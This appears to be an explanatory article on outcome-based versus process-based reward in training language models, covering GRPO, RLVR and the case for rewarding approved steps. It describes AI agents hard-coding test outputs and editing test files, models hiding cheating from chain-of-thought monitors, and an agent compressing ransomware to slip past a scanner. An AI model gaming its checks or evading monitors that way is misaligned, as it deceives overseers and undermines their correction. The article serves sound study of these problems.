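# Outcome-Based Training and the Selection of Methods Nobody Approved

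## Training on results and training on steps

Outcome-based training teaches an AI system by scoring only its final output, such as the answer to a sum or a program that has to pass tests. Process-based training scores the steps along the way. Both can use the same model, tasks and learning algorithm, and differ only in what is scored. AI safety researchers care about the difference because scoring the result rewards whatever method produced it, including methods nobody would have approved, such as cheating on the tests. Some researchers propose rewarding approved steps as a remedy.

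### The training loop

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a task, something scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with another task. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, uses a simple version of this process. Each question comes with a verifier, code that returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, and training pushes the model towards solutions that get a 1.

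The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *grader* assigns the score, called the *reward*. The grader can be a fixed rule, a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding systems, gives the policy a programming puzzle in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a list of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution against those cases. The policy can read, edit and run all four. The benchmark only measures behaviour, but suppose a developer uses the folder in a training loop and gives a reward of 1 if the script reports that every test passed, and 0 otherwise. The policy makes sixteen attempts, and three of them pass.

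### Comparing responses within a group

A reward of 1 carries little information on a task where every attempt gets 1. Training algorithms therefore convert each reward into an *advantage*, which is the response's reward minus the average reward for its group. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, and its magnitude determines the size.

The usual algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. It subtracts the average from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. In the puzzle, with three 1s and thirteen 0s, the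 average is 0.188 and the standard deviation 0.390, so each passing attempt has an advantage of

(1 − 0.188) / 0.390 = +2.08

and each failing attempt has one of −0.48. The update makes the three more likely and the thirteen less so. Any single push is small, because GRPO caps how far one update can exploit a response's advantage and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy.

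When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability of this as *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G, where *p* is the probability that a response passes and G is the group size. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of sixteen has a 44% chance of getting identical rewards. This is common in practice. One small model tested in the paper, with 1.5 billion parameters, earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, before GRPO training began. So reward can make a method more common only if the method appears among the sampled responses and scores higher than another response in the group.

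To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and used 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It graded these responses, about 5.3 million in total, with fixed rules. The model's score on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Rewards for results

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. Training with outcome rewards that come from an automatic check of the final answer is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The best-known early example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. A rule compared the model's final answers to math problems with the known answers, and a grader ran its code for programming contest problems against a fixed set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags, but otherwise did not constrain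 how it reasoned.

DeepSeek did this deliberately, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model did pick up useful habits that nobody had taught it, such as checking its own work and trying another approach. Outcome rewards are appealing largely because the developer can train a model this way without knowing how to reach the right answer, as long as they know what one looks like. But the model is also free to learn bad methods. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says that RLVR "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer, and in practice "correct" means that the grader accepted the answer.

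RLVR is now standard. Raschka (2025) wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that RLVR and GRPO dominated the year, and that essentially every major developer had followed DeepSeek with a reasoning model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach to training large reasoning models after their initial text training, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (August 2026) treats it as a routine part of the training pipeline.

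For software work, developers can produce such graders in bulk. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from real changes programmers made to public code. The pipeline separates each change into the repair and its accompanying tests, then restores the code to its broken state. It keeps the tests as a grader only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The team points out that this kind of reward depends only on the final state of the code. It can show that a patch passes the tests, but not whether the policy arrived at the patch by legitimate means.

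### Three ways to pass

Now open up the three passing attempts at the puzzle.

In the first, the policy works out an algorithm, implements it and runs the tests. In the second, it opens the file of test cases and copies them into its solution as a lookup table that matches each input to its expected output. The program passes every listed case and is useless on any other input. In the third, the policy writes a program that gets several cases wrong, then edits the test file so that the expected outputs match what the program prints.

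All three attempts get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +2.08. GRPO with an outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, so the command that overwrites the expected outputs in the third attempt gets the same advantage as the algorithm in the first. The update makes the policy slightly more likely both to solve the next puzzle honestly and to tamper with the next test file.

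Gabor and colleagues caught commercial coding agents using both cheats, hard-coding test cases and, in one instance, modifying the test script. The example does assume, though, that the policy can write to the files that determine its score. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, are stricter and run the agent's code under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write to the reward file. Precautions like these would stop both cheats as described here, but the reward would still depend on the result alone.

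### Endorsed methods and exploits

An *endorsed method* is a way of doing the task that the people responsible would approve if they understood it. An *unendorsed method* is one they would not approve if they understood it, whether or not it succeeds. A manager who is delighted that the tests passed, but doesn't know that a lookup table produced the results, has not endorsed the lookup table.

Endorsement is a judgement about the method, so it doesn't depend on whether the result is correct. An honest attempt with a bug in it uses an endorsed method but gets a wrong result. In EvilGenie, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, wrote a correct program but used a method that wasn't endorsed. It altered the test script before its last run, even though its program was correct by the original script.

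An *exploit* is an unendorsed method that earns reward without doing the intended task, like the lookup table and the edited test file in the puzzle. *Reward hacking* is a little wider and means earning high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it, though usage varies. *Multi-step SWE* defines it as getting reward without accomplishing the intended task, which excludes the Gemini case. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies behaviour by the act, so an edit to the test file counts even when the submitted program is right. The wider sense is more useful for a question about methods because it includes forbidden acts that lead to good results.

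The two cheats also need different fixes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the environment permits too much. The lookup table belongs mostly in the first group. It satisfies the scoring rule, so the rule needs changing, for instance by testing on inputs withheld from the policy. The edited test file belongs in the second group, and the fix is to lock the file. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since the scoring rule and the environment together make up the task.

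Some methods are hard to classify as endorsed or unendorsed. Gabor and colleagues found programs that solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed guess for large ones. They classed these programs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because such a program might be the model's honest best effort at a puzzle it could not solve. Whether the method counts as endorsed depends on what the people who set the task wanted the model to do when it failed.

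### Rewards for steps

A *process reward* is a score for the individual steps the policy takes to reach a result. Ought, a research organisation, illustrated the idea in April 2022 with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. One of the models, trained only on final answers, was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It gave the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome reward gives that answer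 full credit, while a grader who reads each line can mark the sentence down.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They argued that process supervision more directly rewards a model for following a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. People cannot label millions of responses while training runs, so developers usually train a second model, called a *process reward model*, on the labels to score the steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that normalises these scores against the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A low score therefore reduces the total for its own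 step and the steps before it, but does not affect later steps.

For the puzzle, a step is an action such as opening a file or writing a function. The outcome reward treats the three passing attempts alike, but a reviewer going through the actions would not:

| Attempt | Does the program solve the puzzle? | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome | Step a careful reviewer would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
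| Writes an algorithm | Yes | 1 | +2.08 | None |
| Hard-codes the outputs | Only for the listed cases | 1 | +2.08 | Copying expected outputs into the solution |
| Alters the test file | No | 1 | +2.08 | Changing the expected outputs |

If the rejected step scores low enough, the second and third attempts score below the first, and training favours the honest solution. This is the basis of the case for step rewards, since if only approved steps earn reward, only approved methods should become more common. But the grader's job is difficult. Programmers ordinarily look at test cases, so the grader has to let the policy open the file and object only when it copies the answers out. The grader must also be able to see the step. File edits can be detected, but Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

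DeepSeek decided not to use learned graders for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, either for steps or for outcomes. Retraining them would have taken too much computing power, and in its experience models learned to hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

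## The argument and the people who make it

The argument against outcome rewards has five premises:

1. Many methods reach the same rewarded result.
2. An outcome reward gives all of those methods the same score.
3. Training strengthens whatever methods the policy tries and the grader rewards.
4. Some unendorsed methods are within the policy's reach and pay at least as well as the endorsed ones.
5. A reward for approved steps pays only for methods that an overseer accepts.

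The *overseer* is the person, or the model standing in for a person, who judges the steps. The argument's proponents rarely lay it out this way, and they disagree considerably about how much it proves.

The first three premises follow almost entirely from how the training works. The programming puzzle was one example, since both cheats earned as much reward as the algorithm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older one, in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which earned the same reward as looking for the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

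Premise 4, that exploits are available and rewarded, differs in being an empirical claim whose truth varies from task to task. Uesato and colleagues expected it to be weak in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, and their results fit that. They took a model that had learned to imitate human solutions and trained it further on final answers alone. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They contrast mathematics with the case of an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, which could raise its score by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

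Premise 5 is narrower than it seems. An overseer accepts whatever looks acceptable at the time, so one who misunderstands a step can accept an unendorsed method. The premise also covers only what the reward reinforces, and a model can have habits that didn't come from any reward in this training run.

### Three versions of the conclusion

The weak version of the conclusion, that outcome rewards *permit* unendorsed methods, follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, provided that at least one of the many methods is unendorsed. To deny it for some task, one would have to show that every acceptable-looking result comes from an acceptable method. Premise 3 adds that training will make an unendorsed method more common if one turns up and passes, but the premises don't establish whether one ever will.

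The middle version is that outcome rewards *favour* unendorsed methods under certain conditions. It also needs premise 4, in a slightly stronger form than the one above, because the unendorsed method must get more reward than the honest one. If the lookup table and the algorithm both pass every time, the reward itself favours neither. But on a hard puzzle, where honest attempts fail half the time and the lookup table never does, the lookup table gets more reward on average. So the conditions are roughly that the policy tries the exploit, the grader accepts it, and the honest method fails more often.

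The strong version is that enough optimisation makes unendorsed methods *nearly certain*. This requires premise 4 to hold almost everywhere. Nearly every grader must have a weakness that is easier to exploit than doing the task, and training must eventually find it. Developers must also not notice and fix the weakness first.

None of the three justifies rewarding steps without premise 5 and a judgement that the overseer will be harder to fool than the outcome grader was. Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject step rewards because they think overseers are easy to fool. Someone else could accept that step rewards restrict the policy but think exploits are too rare on their own tasks to justify using them.

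### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea of rewarding approved steps goes back to Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2014 he proposed an agent that acts on approval instead of pursuing a goal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the fullest text, describes an AI called Arthur that estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, whereas a goal-directed program plays moves that win.

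The drawback is that an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two would make. Christiano's answer is to strengthen Hugh. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. Billions of carefully rated small choices could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

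In return, mistakes should be milder. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it.

Christiano thought only some kinds of approval would work, though. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is probably the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to either mark down risky behaviour or penalise a collapse much more heavily than excessive caution. Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's ratings might find those actions. He hoped to avoid this by making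 the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too.

The proposal is the source of premise 5 but barely covers the first three, because it describes how an agent should choose and not how to train one. At first Christiano doubted that developers could find such an agent by searching through opaque candidates for one that scores well, which is close to what training a neural network does. An agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later came to think that developers probably could find one this way.

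### Ought and "safety by construction"

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun turned the contrast into one about training in their April 2022 post for Ought. In the forum version, they give most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun described a spectrum from process to outcome and expected most real systems to end up somewhere in the middle. For a system that advises a business, the outcome end means training a network on decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, with the eventual returns as the score. At the process end, the system imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. In between, the system imitates human decisions but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good.

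One of their reasons for preferring the process end is that for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Another reason is safety. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies, which don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems get smarter, more effort goes into scoring well on the proxies. They write that if compromising sensors or corrupting institutions is an easier way to get a high score, "this will eventually happen".

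This strong version of the conclusion is conditional. Stuhlmüller and Byun give a reason to expect proxies to be imperfect, but they do not show that exploiting the imperfection will usually be easier than doing the work. It might not be easier for a task with a very good grader.

They describe supervising process as "safety by construction", but claim only that people *may* be able to avoid the failure if they understand the role of each component and have built each one based on arguments that it would do its job. This also depends on the system having components. For answering questions, for example, Ought imagined one network that writes search queries, another that pulls out relevant passages and a third that summarises them, each trained separately on human demonstrations or feedback.

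A step reward applied to one large network is a much looser arrangement, because the overseer sees the text and actions the network produces but doesn't know what its parts do. Ought acknowledged a version of this problem, since training always adjusts a network's layers to whatever makes the whole work well. So "safety by construction" doesn't describe most of what people now call process supervision, even if the safety argument partly applies.

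### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) compares two ways of learning a task. If you know what the result should look like, you can learn by trial and error, trying strategies until one works. Alternatively, an expert can coach you on the processes that lead to success. Whether you succeed during practice may then hardly matter, because you are working on your technique.

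Anthropic writes that under trial and error, the learner's strategy is "determined entirely by the desired outcome". Taken literally, this conflicts with premise 1, because if many methods reach the outcome, the outcome can't determine which one the learner picks. But the rest of the sentence adds that the learner will ideally settle on a strategy that takes little effort. So among the strategies that reach the outcome, the learner's choice depends on effort. This is a middle-version claim, since it implies that training will favour cheating only where cheating takes less effort.

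Anthropic expected three benefits from coaching. Experts would still understand the steps AI systems take, because each step has to be justified to people before they encourage it. Systems would get no reward for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways. They should also get no reward for gathering resources or deceiving people along the way, since humans "or their proxies" would give those individual acts negative feedback. The third benefit is the hardest for the overseer to secure, because it requires recognising a single step as part of a deception.

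Anthropic limited the claim to a "conceptual level". The topics it listed for investigation included the limitations of process-oriented learning and the safety problems that might arise from mixing it with outcome-based training. Even so, it thought process-oriented learning "may be the most promising path" to safe and transparent systems up to human level and somewhat beyond.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* followed in May 2023 and made only the weak version of the argument, that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process". OpenAI added that nobody knew how far its results would generalise beyond mathematics.

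In the paper behind that announcement, Lightman and colleagues went further, calling process supervision "inherently safer" and warning that, in the worst case, models could become misaligned after learning to exploit an outcome reward. Their experiments don't test either claim, because the researchers didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They sampled many solutions to each problem from a fixed model and compared how well two graders picked out a correct one. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the grader trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 100 samples per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers. This is good evidence that step labels make a better grader, but not about which methods a model would learn from either grader.

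### How strong, and how soon

| Source | Claim about outcome rewards | Version | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, 2022 | Gaming will eventually happen if it is the easier route | Strong, with a condition | Once systems are good at gaming their metrics |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Training may find obscure strategies if they are the easiest way to a high rating | Middle | Depends on the task, and less in mathematics than elsewhere |
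| Anthropic, 2023 | The learner settles on a low-cost strategy that reaches the outcome | Middle | Mainly a concern about advanced systems |
| OpenAI, 2023 | They may reward an unaligned process | Weak | No date given |

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 that alignment was not yet a prominent issue, because AI systems weren't good at gaming metrics. The catastrophes they had in mind were a few decades away, but the gaming began much sooner. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that a model had discovered two exploits during training that affected nearly all of its training environments. OpenAI also found that its more capable models were better at exploiting flawed rewards.

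The OpenAI team noticed both exploits and fixed the bugs behind them, after which the rate of cheating plummeted. The episode supports the middle version of the argument, but the strong version also requires models to find exploits that developers keep missing.

In *MONA*, the Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a form of step approval for very capable future systems. They say it is "probably unnecessary" for current systems, and that developers should first get better at monitoring for reward hacking. They expect monitoring to stop working as tasks become more complex, success becomes vaguer and agents gain more influence over their own ratings.

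They illustrate the change with an agent that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A simple scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. But if developers use the scanner's results as a training signal, a capable agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. On this account, when the argument becomes serious depends on how good the exploits are compared with the detection.

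They are less reserved about the general tendency. They write that where the reward differs from what the designers want, the policies with the highest returns will tend not to do quite what was wanted, especially as reinforcement learning improves. That comes close to the strong version, but not doing quite what was wanted is far less serious than Ought's corrupted institutions. A model could almost always cut corners without ever doing anything catastrophic, so an argument that models will cut corners doesn't establish that they will cause a catastrophe.

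### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand now

OpenAI still accepts the diagnosis but has largely reversed its advice about written reasoning. In 2023 it said that rewarding each step of a chain of thought had an alignment benefit. In March 2025 it recommended that developers avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. When it penalised a model for thinking about cheating, the model cheated less, but the monitor reading its chain of thought missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

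In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described training as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward final answer, without penalizing the reasoning itself. This nearly restates premises 2 and 3, and OpenAI now finds it reassuring. If the reasoning has to help the model reach its answer, and the model has no incentive to make the reasoning look good, then people who read it should be able to learn what the model is doing.

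The reversal is weaker evidence against step rewards than it might seem. In the March 2025 experiment, OpenAI added a penalty to an ordinary reward for completing the task, and the monitor that triggered the penalty read only the model's reasoning, not its actions. Cheating therefore still earned a reward, as long as the model didn't write about it. In one example, the model gutted a test while its reasoning looked innocent, which OpenAI pointed out was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. An overseer who checked the edits to the test files could have rejected the step.

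Anthropic's practice seems to have moved in the same direction. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, recounts a disclosure in Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos model. A technical error had let about 8% of chains of thought reach the reward function, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood also lists an earlier, smaller error affecting Opus 4.6.

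A company applying the 2023 coaching idea to written reasoning would have graded those chains of thought on purpose. Anthropic reported the grading as a mistake. It could still reward approved actions without grading the reasoning, and it still hosts the 2023 essay on its website. It is unclear whether Anthropic still considers process-oriented learning the most promising path.

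## Why a rewarded result leaves the method open

*Underdetermination* is the fact that many different methods can produce the same rewarded result. It combines the first two premises of the argument, and for outcome rewards it follows from the definition. Write τ for a whole response, with every action and line of reasoning in it, and s(τ) for the state it ends in, such as a final answer or a finished program. An outcome reward then has the form

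R(τ) = g(s(τ))

where g is the grader. If two responses end in the same state, they get the same reward whatever happened on the way, and replacing g with a better grader doesn't change that.

Responses can also get the same reward even when they end in different states. The algorithm and the lookup table in the programming puzzle are different programs, and a better grader could tell them apart. Better grading could therefore narrow the choice of methods that outcome rewards leave open, but even a perfect grader would not eliminate it.

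### Equal pay for every passing method

The goal of training with a pass-or-fail reward is to maximise the pass rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that if at least two outputs pass, infinitely many policies are optimal, because every policy that produces only passing outputs has a pass rate of 1. In the puzzle, a policy that always writes a working algorithm is optimal, as is one that always copies out the expected outputs and one that tosses a coin to decide between them.

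GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model breaks this tie. As the weight on the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with its failing outputs removed and the rest scaled up to fill the gap:

p\*(y) = a(y) / A₁ if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Here a(y) is the probability of output y under the starting model, and A₁ is that model's overall pass rate. Suppose the starting model passes the puzzle with an algorithm 6% of the time, with a lookup table 3% of the time and by editing the test file 1% of the time. A₁ is then 10%, so the filtered model uses the three methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The honest method and the two cheats all become ten times as common.

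In practice, a network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that a shrinking penalty then pushes training towards a small number of passing outputs. In a toy example with three passing outputs, one policy passes 93% of the time and almost preserves the starting model's proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once the penalty is small enough, the second policy scores better in training because it passes more often.

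Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, also conclude that ties don't last. They group responses into strategies according to whether making one response more likely makes the others more likely too. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups matched recognisable solution methods. Making one solution more likely tended to do the same for others that used its method, but had little effect on solutions that used different methods or made them less likely. They prove that, under some assumptions about step sizes and response lengths, GRPO and two related algorithms soon put nearly all the probability on one strategy.

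In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed as well. This collapse can't be inevitable, since R1-Zero improved a lot over a long training run, and they also expect some runs to escape it. But the proof doesn't guarantee that people would endorse the surviving strategy.

### Credit for individual steps

When two responses earn the same reward, GRPO gives every step in them equal credit. PPO can credit steps differently because it uses a second network to estimate the chance of success as the response unfolds. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, in algorithms like PPO, a token gets a positive advantage exactly when it raises the probability of reaching a correct solution.

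Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derive a similar rule for a simplified model of training without a second network. For each step the policy could take, they compare two pass rates:

ρ = P(pass | step taken) / P(pass | step not taken)

On average, training makes the step more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if ρ is below 1. This happens even though training reinforces every step in a passing response equally, because helpful steps appear in more of those responses. If the right steps have a clear enough advantage, training provably finds the right sequence, in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on a worse sequence, and a poor starting model can be enough to cause this.

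So outcome rewards do select for useful steps, but a step counts as useful if it gets the response past the grader. In the puzzle, one of the sixteen attempts copied the expected outputs into its solution, and it passed. Two of the other fifteen passed. The pass rate with copying was therefore 1 / (2/15) = 7.5 times the pass rate without it, so training treats copying as a very useful step.

### Three kinds of unendorsed success

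A method nobody approved can succeed in three ways. An *unsound success* is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. A *false success* is a wrong result that the grader accepts. A *forbidden success* is a right result reached by means that the people responsible would not approve.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) includes in its appendix an example of a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. The researchers trained a small model on hard competition problems and rewarded it for correct answers. One problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with vertices at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model concluded that the region was a triangle with vertices at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). It took the base as 6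 and the height as 1.5, and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The answer is correct even though the shape is wrong, so a grader that checks only the answer is right to accept it.

The lookup table is a false success because the grader should have rejected it. In EvilGenie, Gemini CLI wrote a correct program that deserved to pass, but it also edited the test script, which makes the result a forbidden success.

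| Kind | Is the result right? | Example | Does it need a faulty grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound success | Yes | A square measured as a triangle | No |
| False success | No | A lookup table that passes the listed tests | Yes |
| Forbidden success | Yes | A correct program submitted after altering the test script | No |

A grader that compared the script with the original would have caught Gemini, but only because the method left a trace in the final state. If Gemini had restored the script before finishing, the files would have had the same contents as after an honest run, and no check of those contents could have told the two runs apart.

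Whether a case is a forbidden success or a false success can depend on what the developer wanted. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that nudges its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The users really are satisfied, so this is a forbidden success if the developer wanted satisfied users. If the developer wanted good help and used satisfaction only to measure it, the grader has accepted a false success.

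Training on many questions weeds out some unsound methods. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2, so over many fractions this method would earn less reward than proper arithmetic. Unsound methods are harder to remove when they work across the whole training set, as memorizing the answers would.

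### How often right answers have wrong reasoning

Unsound success is the easiest of the three to count, since researchers can check the working behind correct answers. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022 with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained one model to imitate human solutions and another only on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two models got about the same number of answers wrong, but 19.8% of the second model's correct answers had a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the first's. The annotators who checked the reasoning often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if we count only the solutions that both annotators faulted, and rises to 31.7% if we count those that either faulted.

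The team also found that outcome labels could partly replace step labels. They trained a grader to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When they trained with this grader instead of checking final answers directly, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They guess that recognising a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the answer, and warn that this may not carry over to other subjects.

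The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning is larger on harder problems. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The models answered 117 of 146 problems correctly, but their reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those cases. They correctly answered 13 of the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of those 13 solutions was sound. Typical faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples and assuming what was to be proved.

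The test was strict because one unjustified step was enough to fail a solution. A contestant who only has to write down a number might reasonably guess from a pattern. The study also didn't test the same models before their outcome training, so it can't show that the training made their reasoning worse.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined which steps an outcome reward would reinforce at the start of training. They sampled 1,000 solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters and had another model judge each step. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Across those 388 solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO would have made them more likely. The opposite error was more common, since 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right, and GRPO would have made them less likely.

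*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compares image-and-text reasoning models before and after outcome training. Training raised the share of correct answers but left unchanged the share that were both correct and supported by their reasoning, so the net gain was entirely in correct answers that their reasoning didn't support.

### Where the unexplained leaps come from

Mang and colleagues studied how a model could so often get the right answer from bad reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an outcome reward and sorted the flaws in its correct solutions into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. The strangest were what they call *Miracle Steps*, where the model writes down the correct expression after confused working that doesn't justify it.

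In one of their examples, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. It tried two simple pairs, which failed. It then tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, and this pair happens to be the answer. It checked the case n = 1 and wrote that it had found the only solution.

To see whether the model already had the answers, the researchers had it answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. Luck can't explain this on the AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems where it had made a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

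This fits the idea that the model had seen many of the answers during pretraining and jumped to the remembered answer when its reasoning failed. The link is correlational, however, and the model may also have been good at narrowing down plausible answers. Either way, it could reach the correct answer without relying on its reasoning, and an outcome reward gives full reward to answers reached that way.

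However, when the team replaced the outcome reward with one that scored the reasoning against a checklist for each problem, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 in their tests. Small slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributed to the model writing out more of its working. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the checklists and judged the final solutions, although the team checked some of its verdicts by hand and found no bias towards their method.

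Larger models made similar mistakes. The researchers picked 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, because these 32 were chosen as likely to produce flawed reasoning.

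### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with how it gets the answer. Yu and colleagues designed two measures to detect this.

*Causal importance* measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer as before. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the difference over every cutting point:

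causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the score is close to zero, the model gave its answer about the same probability before the reasoning as after it.

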